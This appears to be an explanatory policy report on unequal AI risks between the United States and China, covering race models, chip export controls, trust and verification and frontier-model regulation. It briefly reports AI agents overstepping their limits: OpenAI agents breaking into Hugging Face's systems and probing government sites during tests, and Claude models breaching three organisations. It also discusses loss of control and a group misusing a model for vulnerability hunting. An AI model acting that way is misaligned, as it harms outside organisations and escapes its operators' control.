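# Unequal AI Risks in the United States and China, and the Problem of Trust Between Them

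## The two AI powers and what makes a risk unequal

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in both countries describe the field as a contest between them. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman referred in May 2026 to the "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Around the same time, President Donald Trump told Fox News that other nations were in the race "but mostly it is the two of us", in an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two industries work under different laws, buy different chips and release their products in different ways, so a given AI danger rarely affects both countries equally. As a result, a rule that one government considers an easy way to protect itself can seem burdensome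 and useless to the other.

Senior officials in both countries describe the other country as an AI risk. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). That month Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen cited what the models can do and did not allege that anyone had used either against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

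Yet both governments now also say that some AI risks need joint handling. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI; in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them. Xi told Trump at that meeting that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the Xinhua wording that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted. Trump's enthusiasm has limits: he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree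 on human control of military SI* recorded. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Beijing's texts say "AI".)

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the word "risk" covers two different things. One is the danger that the rival gets ahead, which was the subject of Bessent's remark in June. No agreement can reduce that danger for both sides at once, since anything that reassures one government worries the other. The other is a loss that neither government wants, such as an AI system escaping its operators or a criminal using one to shut down a power grid. Most of the risks that diplomats argue about fall between these two, with both countries exposed but not equally.

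### Cause, exposure and containment

An asymmetric risk is a risk that the two countries do not share equally, because they differ in how likely they are to cause it, how exposed they are to it, or how well they can contain it. The three parts can come apart. A country may cause little of a risk and suffer most of it, or suffer it while the means of stopping it sit abroad. A rough formula for the loss that country *i* should expect in a year makes the structure plain:

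$$L_i = \sum_j p_j \, h_{ij} \, (1 - c_{ij})$$

Here $p_j$ is the chance that a model built in country *j* plays a part in a harmful event, $h_{ij}$ is the damage the event would do in country *i* if nobody intervened, and $c_{ij}$ is the fraction of that damage that people prevent. Nobody can estimate these terms with much confidence, but a large difference in one can cancel or magnify a difference in another. The people who prevent the damage need not live in country *i*.

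Suppose criminals use a model built in one country to hack a hospital in the other country and lock its patient records until the hospital pays.

It can be hard to attribute an AI risk to one country, because the model's developer and the attacker may be in different places. Martin describes a real case. Anthropic, an American developer, reported in September 2026 that a Chinese-speaking group had used its model Claude to hunt for software vulnerabilities and had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. An American official could present the case as a Chinese threat, and a Chinese official could present it as a hazard of American technology. Both would have a point, because the developer could have refused the requests and the police in Hunan could have stopped the operators.

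The hospital and its patients are exposed first, and how badly they are harmed depends on practical matters such as whether the hospital keeps offline backups. The damage can also spread to other countries. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which spread out of control and hit Russia, where it originated. A flaw in widely sold software is present in both countries' hospitals, so the attacker's own country is seldom wholly safe from it. The response of the victim's government creates a second kind of exposure. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that officials could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. If they did, harm that began in one country's hospital would endanger both countries.

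Containment depends on how the developer released the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for suspicious requests, cut off an account and tighten the safeguards for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so anyone can run and alter it and nobody can recall it. An attacker can remove the safeguards and run the model on his own machines, where no company can see his requests.

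Most leading American models are closed, while Chinese developers favour open weights, so the outcome of the hospital example depends on whose model the attacker uses. If the attacker used a closed American model against a Chinese hospital, the American company that runs the model could cut off access. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China, so the hospital's defenders may be unable to test their network with the model used to attack it. If the attacker used an open-weight Chinese model against an American hospital, nobody in Beijing or elsewhere could shut the model off, but the American defenders could download it and look for vulnerabilities first.

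An invented example shows how much this part alone can matter. A hospital faces a 10% chance each year of an attack that would do $100 million of damage. If the developer's monitoring and the hospital's own defences together prevent 80% of the damage, the expected loss is $2 million a year. If there is no monitoring and the hospital's defences prevent only 20%, the expected loss from the same attack is $8 million a year. The real gap may well be smaller, because the Hunan group was using a closed model and the developer's oversight did not stop the group from finding several flaws.

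### Frontier models, training compute and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model can lose the label when better ones appear. New abilities tend to appear first in frontier models, so officials who worry about hacking or biological weapons watch these models most closely.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a common type of language model, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Training on this scale requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which is why governments that want to slow or monitor AI development often start with chips. However,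 a model's training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous it is.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Unlike the hospital attack, it has no criminal behind it. A day after Chen's article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a new version of its AI governance framework that lists loss of control as a core risk. CNAS also takes the problem seriously and offers NotPetya as a parallel. The parallel is loose, since people wrote NotPetya as a weapon and released it on purpose, but they also could not keep the damage where they wanted it.

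CNAS and Chen disagree about which country is more likely to cause such an accident. CNAS argued in April 2025 that China's "deficient safety culture" was probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk, despite the Chinese government's regulations. Chen's article points to American models instead, because of their abilities. Neither is a neutral judge of the other's country. CNAS focuses on how carefully people handle a system, and Chen on how much the system can do. Both factors affect the probability of an accident, and a careful developer with a very powerful model may or may not be a smaller hazard than a careless one with a weaker model.

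### The developers and the agencies

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The Chinese developers best known abroad are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). These are companies rather than government ministries, and small teams inside them hold much of the practical knowledge of how frontier models behave.

Governments are therefore partial outsiders to the subject. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 survey of both bureaucracies, finds an "expertise-authority gap" in each, meaning that the people who can test a model and the people who can give orders about it are mostly different people.

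In Washington, the Treasury matters because Bessent leads the trade negotiations that led to the AI talks, although AI is not traditionally Treasury business and his staff is small. The Commerce Department administers export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing services abroad. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI evaluate advanced models, but it cannot license a model or block its release. CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026, the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations.

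China's Cyberspace Administration has the most control over domestic AI products, because public AI services must pass a security review and register before launch. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity and the rank to direct the other bodies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research funding. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, has gained influence through its control over data centres and investment. China has no equivalent of CAISI. The closest body is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

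This affects how well the two countries can contain an attack. If someone used an American model to attack a Chinese hospital, Beijing's diplomats could call the Treasury, which does not know the model, or CAISI, which may know it well but cannot order the developer to do anything. If someone used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, an American official's call would go to China's foreign ministry.

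### Where the two industries stand in late 2026

American companies lead on the most capable models, and their government says the margin is wide. Trump claimed in May to be ahead "by a lot", and Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us", though neither gave a measurement. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI processor, was still the best one that China could buy under licence. Chinese firms had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought "probably many years behind". The US government also takes a levy on sales of this class of chip, according to a joint text by American and Chinese experts from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Training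 a single frontier system costs billions of dollars, and ABC News describes an American industry with the best chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres. China competes hardest on adoption. Its State Council issued an "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 to promote the use of AI, and its developers offer cheaper, open models that have won customers even among American companies.

Bessent is a negotiator with a reason to boast, so his estimates of the gap deserve some skepticism. His remark in September that the United States needs more open models of its own to counter China is more telling, because it concedes an American weakness. A lead at the frontier and a lead in open models also produce different risks. The country ahead at the frontier will probably be the first to build a model with some new and dangerous ability, while the country that supplies the world's cheap open models is more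 likely to have built the model an attacker runs. An American company that runs its business on a Chinese model also takes on that model's faults, so risks now cross the Pacific through ordinary commerce as well as through attacks.

### Trust and verification

Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, while verification uses set procedures to check whether that side is keeping an agreement. Either can exist without the other, though people often confuse them. A government may trust a promise it cannot check, and it may also successfully check the behaviour of a government it does not trust.

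The November understanding on military AI shows the difference. VOA reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks; the public knows of it because Bessent described it on television. An American general who relied on it would have to trust that China would honour it. Bessent's other plans would provide something a little closer to evidence. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, while harbouring "no illusions" about their differences. Learning how a rival tests its models is useful, but it does not show that the rival ran those tests on any particular model or acted on the results.

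The same distinction applies to accusations. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that China would frequently use AI for hacking by 2028, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning dismissed the claim as a smear without evidence, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). Forecasting a rival's behaviour always involves guessing its intentions, so inspecting China's present conduct could not have settled whether the British judgement was right.

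Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that AI systems are so opaque and change so fast that intentions become hard to verify and risks hard to assess. Nobody can verify an intention directly, and even good evidence about conduct leaves much uncertain, because the same model on the same chips can serve a hospital or a hacking unit. She also thinks the two countries expect trust and verification to come in a different order. In Western security practice, as she describes it, rules and transparency gradually produce trust. Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a precondition, and consider formal cooperation on sensitive technology too risky without it. If she is right, an American offer to begin with inspections would require Beijing to accept checks before it trusts Washington, and a Chinese call for mutual confidence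 would require Washington to trust Beijing before it has any evidence. Xiao proposes beginning with narrower work, such as exchanging information about AI failures and accidents, whose purpose would be "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

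## How competition and chip controls affect safety effort

Safety work uses time and computing power that a developer could spend on making its next model more capable. A developer that is far ahead can spare some of both, but one with a rival close behind may decide that it can't. A government that regards falling behind as its biggest AI risk, as Bessent does, has little reason to urge that developer to be cautious. This reasoning could lead a government to try to calm the competition, or to try instead to get so far ahead that its own developers have time to be careful. Washington has mostly tried to get ahead, and it uses export controls on chips to hold China back.

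### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a well-known mathematical form of this argument, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets as how fast the team could develop the technology without precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is $c - s$, so any increase in safety reduces its speed by the same amount, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the first AI counts, so the outcome depends on the winner's precautions and not on the other teams'. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

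A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, and everyone receives 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are only two teams and each knows exactly how capable the other is. The leader's capability exceeds the rival's by $D$ (Armstrong and colleagues write it Δ). A lead of 0.2 is a head start that the leader would use up by making its safety level 0.2 higher than the rival's. The leader picks a safety level $s$, and the rival can respond in two ways:

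- It can stay behind. The leader's AI then succeeds with probability $s$, which is worth $1 - e$ to the rival, so the rival expects $s(1 - e)$.
- It can undercut the leader. To win, it has to lower its own safety to just below $s - D$, and since its AI then succeeds with about that probability, it expects about $s - D$.

Undercutting pays when $s - D$ is greater than $s(1 - e)$, which simplifies to $s > D/e$. The most safety that the leader can afford is therefore

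$$s_{top} = \min\left(\frac{D}{e},\ 1\right)$$

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and disaster follows four times out of five. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.5. At that level, the rival expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from staying behind and slightly less from undercutting the leader, which means cutting its own precautions to win, so it stays behind. If the leader tried 0.6, the rival would expect 0.36 from staying behind and about 0.4 from undercutting, so it would undercut. The leader can choose full safety without being undercut only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

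These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real lead in units of safety. The formula is more useful for comparing policies. For example, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, $e$, but the derivation uses only the rival's. By this logic, how cautious a leading American team can be depends on how much the Chinese side would mind an American victory, not on American feelings about China.

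A government that believed the odds were anywhere near this bad might well prefer that everyone stop, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also examine how the teams' knowledge affects the danger. They write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, but the results in the body of the paper are a little less clear-cut.

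The calculation needs one more quantity, µ, the top of the range from which the teams' capabilities come. When µ is large, differences in ability decide the race and cutting corners gains a team little. When µ is small, cutting corners can win it. Putting two teams into the paper's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
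|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, enmity 0.4 | 38% | 76% | 59% |

In both rows, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this always holds. A team that doesn't know where it stands takes moderate precautions, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind reduces its precautions accordingly. But the lower row shows an exception to the abstract's claim. When enmity is low and cutting corners is advantageous, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

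In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described real teams as close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that developers publish test results for each new model. The public-information column probably fits competition among American companies best. Trump's and Bessent's claims about the size of the American lead, for which they gave no measurements, suggest that the two governments have a less clear view of their relative positions.

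The result concerns only knowledge of capability, so it does not show that the United States and China should tell each other less in general. Teams in the model cannot check one another's precautions before choosing their own, and that is the information an inspector would want. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing will produce secrecy anyway, and that robust public debate about the dangers will suffer.

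### Are the two countries in the same race?

The model needs a finishing line, a single prize and a clear list of contestants. All three are doubtful.

The contestants could be two states or a dozen companies. A developer's safety effort is limited by its lead over its closest rival, whatever country that rival is in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other at least as closely as any of them competes with a Chinese firm, so an American developer could be a year ahead of China and still have no time to spare. More contestants also increase the risk. With public information, µ = 2 and enmity 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) in 37 countries. Several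 of the programmes were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 were probably never in contention, but with so many developers, the least cautious one may set the level of risk for everybody.

The two governments also describe different goals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In December 2025, a White House spokesperson talked about ensuring the "dominance of the American tech stack", according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. China's AI Plus plan aims for wide adoption, which cheap open models help achieve. Companies in each country have commercial reasons to act in line with these goals. An American developer that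 spends billions of dollars on one system has to sell something that cheaper rivals can't match, while a Chinese developer with fewer chips can attract customers with lower prices.

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors were sitting in Hong Kong in late 2026 because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports. A government that cared above all about reaching the frontier first would have let them in. Beijing evidently cares a great deal about not depending on American suppliers, even if that slows its progress somewhat.

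Chinese companies have shown more interest in the frontier than their government's plan suggests. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, ByteDance and Alibaba quickly asked Nvidia about large orders. *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (Business Day, 2025) reports that they wanted the chip for training new models, since Chinese processors were better suited to inference (running existing models). A manager at the Chinese cloud provider SuperCloud said in the same report that the training of leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia cards. According to CNA, citing the technology publication The Information, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July 2026 that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, an exception for the work that produces frontier models.

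Demand for training chips is only indirect evidence that Chinese developers are trying to finish first, because a company content to stay six months behind the Americans would need many of the same chips. But a fast follower affects the leader too, because the model depends on the size of the gap between them. American executives can therefore feel pressure from Chinese developers who aren't trying to finish first.

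The weakest assumption is that there is a single prize. The second company to build a powerful model still sells it, so companies gain less by undercutting each other on safety. A trailing model can also do serious harm, especially if its developer has published the weights, so the losers' precautions matter too.

The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, which is not true when risk is asymmetric. Suppose the rival keeps a payoff of $r$ instead of 0 if the leader's AI goes wrong, because most of the damage stays in the leader's country. Staying behind is now worth $s(1 - e) + (1 - s)r$ to the rival, and the most safety the leader can maintain without being overtaken becomes $(D + r)/(e + r)$. With $D = 0.2$, $e = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, that is a third instead of a fifth. A rival that is partly sheltered from the leader's accidents has less reason to gamble on winning. The effect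 disappears when the damage spreads everywhere, as the damage from NotPetya threatened to.

### Does a lead buy safety?

If the model is roughly right, we should expect developers with a comfortable lead to take more care than developers without one. Anthropic has more or less written this into its rules. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its conditions for developing more dangerous models, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

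There is a reasonable argument for the change. If a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the careless one finishes first, and the pause has made the world more dangerous. But the condition leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as a significant lead, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

Events later in 2026 fit the model less well. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for desired behaviour) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned frontier training run until 28 August. Anthropic's Claude models also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*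 (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

Both companies stopped work that mattered to them, even though neither had much of a lead over the other. On the simplest reading of the formula, a developer with no lead takes no precautions.

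Part of the explanation may be that the model includes only one kind of accident, a disaster that ruins everyone equally. The accidents of 2026 were much smaller, and they hurt the responsible company more than its competitors because it faced angry victims, official inquiries and nervous customers. A company has selfish reasons to avoid such accidents however close the race is. Pausing also puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its nearest competitor has just had an accident.

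The pauses were brief or partial, though, and they came after something had gone wrong. They are decent evidence that companies in close competition will stop for a few weeks when an accident forces them to act. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether any of them would stop for six months because of a worrying test result. The other half of the prediction is also untested, since no frontier developer has had a large, secure lead and chosen to use it to improve safety.

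Racing can also reduce safety in a way that the model leaves out. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assume that a developer is safe as long as its models are no more capable than it knows how to handle. Researchers raise that limit partly by using today's AI systems to study safety. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before newer ones replace it. They therefore know less about safety when AI reaches any given level of capability, even if no company has deliberately skipped a precaution.

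How a leader gets its lead therefore matters. A developer that pulls ahead by speeding up loses some of the research time it hoped to gain. The best safety argument for export controls is that a government can use them to slow the rival instead, so the lead grows and the leader keeps its time.

### What the United States restricts

The present controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and supercomputer items that could help modernise China's military. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how a revision a year later extended the controls to weaker chips, more types of chipmaking equipment and more countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through third parties. In December 2024 the department added controls meant to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips, according to the Bureau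 of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

Trump then loosened the rules for one class of chip. Until December 2025 the best Nvidia processor that China could legally buy was the H20, and the H200 is almost six times as powerful. Since 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered applications to sell H200s and similar chips to China case by case, where it previously presumed that it would refuse. The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

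- China's total purchases of a product may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China may not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that a banned organisation can't use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

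The American government also takes a 25% cut of the sales. Chips faster than the H200, including Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin lines, stay off limits. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the most advanced. His policy seems to be selling China old chips while keeping it a couple of generations behind.

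### Why so few H200s reached China

Chinese firms wanted H200s, but sales were low because their own government hindered purchases. Bessent's remark that the firms had ordered few gives the wrong impression that demand was weak.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for purchases of up to 75,000 chips. The companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and Nvidia had yet to deliver any chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Several large internet companies later obtained only about 10,000 chips each, CNA reports, and the approvals that officials discussed in July could have totaled fewer than 200,000 chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive,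 Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Beijing did not want its companies to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. It also reportedly feared that the chips contained hidden vulnerabilities, because every H200 passed through American territory on its way to China. The detour lets Washington collect its 25% and reassure itself by testing the chips, but it also makes Beijing more suspicious of them.

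Meanwhile the shortage in China got worse. By the end of October the asking price of a server with eight H200s had passed 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing caused much of the H200 shortage, so the high price doesn't prove that American controls work, although people often cite such prices as proof. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington does forbid, cost more than 20 million yuan. Chinese companies clearly had the money and wanted more chips, and they bought what they could get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

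### The November limits on remote access

As chip controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers, who could use the chips without owning them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains why this appeared to be legal. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether renting counted.

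The interim rule of November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The requirement also covers operators of existing data centres, who have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain permission to continue. Exporters also need a licence to send any advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for systems that recommend products or content to users.

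The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750 H100s or H200s. The two figures agree if the chips VOA refers to are a little more than twice as powerful. The limit allows about $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second at 16 bits. At that peak speed, a training run of $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, enough for a model with 100 billion parameters, would take three months, and probably twice that in practice. A Chinese firm could still train a respectable model this way, but it would struggle to train a frontier model before the frontier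 advanced.

The rule may not survive in this form. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its authority, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule always banned such rentals, although companies relied on the opposite reading for three years.

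Politics inside the administration also shaped the rule. The Commerce Department issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent had complained the week before about Commerce's delays in restricting chips. Other administration policies were softer. Trump put off tougher chip limits before his meeting with Xi, telling reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

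### Do the controls make anyone safer?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the one resource in which the United States has a clear advantage. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, called advanced chips "the one thing holding China back in AI" when he criticised the H200 sales in December 2025. Demand from Chinese developers gives his claim good support, as does a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, carried by Business Day. The review found that elite universities and organisations linked to China's military had tried to get H200s through unofficial channels. This finding also counts against the controls, because a grey market of that size means that some chips are getting past them.

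David Sacks, who led White House AI policy at the time of the H200 decision, took the opposite view. He and others in the administration argued that selling China good American chips would give Huawei and other Chinese firms less incentive to catch up. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies had intensified work on their own AI chips since the 2022 bans and that Huawei's Ascend 910C had made significant progress.

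The claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is plausible, because Huawei gains customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Nobody knows how large the effect is, since China might have backed its chipmakers heavily anyway. Four years after the first controls, Chinese chips still could not match the H200 for training, so any speedup had not closed that gap. Sacks's remedy of selling American chips to China can only slow Chinese chipmaking if Beijing lets companies buy them, and it mostly refused. China seems likely to build its own chip industry under either American policy. The remaining disagreement is about how much frontier training Chinese developers can do before that industry catches up.

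Chinese officials object to the purpose of the controls as well as their effects. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far and suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, called the policy "technological containment" and attributed the timing of the November rule to pressure from Congress and a power struggle between departments, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

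American officials reply that they are keeping weapons technology from a military rival, and the rules of 2022 and 2024 do refer to military uses. The text of the January 2026 rule weakens this defense and supports the Chinese complaint on this point, because another of the rule's aims is to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. That goal concerns relative position, so it would apply to a Chinese hospital's chips as much as to an army's.

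This complaint matters in the race model because controls can change both numbers in the formula. Suppose they double the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4. If Chinese enmity stays at 0.4, the leader can choose full safety. But if China concludes that the United States means to keep it down permanently, and its enmity doubles to 0.8, safety stays at 0.5, the same as without the controls. The real effect on enmity is unknown, though China has shown that it will retaliate. In October 2025, a month after the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics and weapons need. Both governments then suspended those measures under a trade truce.

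In the model, leaders also use any spare lead for safety because they have no other use for it. A real company can use its lead to offer more products, lower prices or develop its next AI model faster. The January rule sets conditions on supply, customers and chip performance, but requires nothing of the American developers whose lead the controls protect.

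## What each government can require of AI developers

No federal statute tells American AI developers how to test a frontier model or when to withhold one, though state laws cover some of this. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states on 2 December as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". China has national rules for any company that offers a chatbot to the public there, and officials enforce them. The Chinese system is stricter in most respects, but its binding rules mainly concern what a chatbot may tell people. They do much less about a model that could escape its operators or help someone build a weapon.

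Suppose a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, using $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and sells access to it. A few months later, the model does serious damage. The Hangzhou case is set slightly in the future, because the largest known Chinese training runs had used only about a tenth as much computing by October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

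### Training the model

The company in San Francisco can start without anyone's permission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

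The company does all the required testing itself. Every three months, unless it arranges another schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. This requirement matters because a company may use a new model for months before outsiders know it exists.

In Hangzhou, most of the training falls outside China's main AI rules. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, exempt research that does not provide services to the public in mainland China, though they require providers to get their training data from lawful sources. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, added the law's first mention of AI, but the new article mostly commits the state to supporting research and monitoring risks. It sets no level of computing power or ability at which a developer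 must test a model or stop training it.

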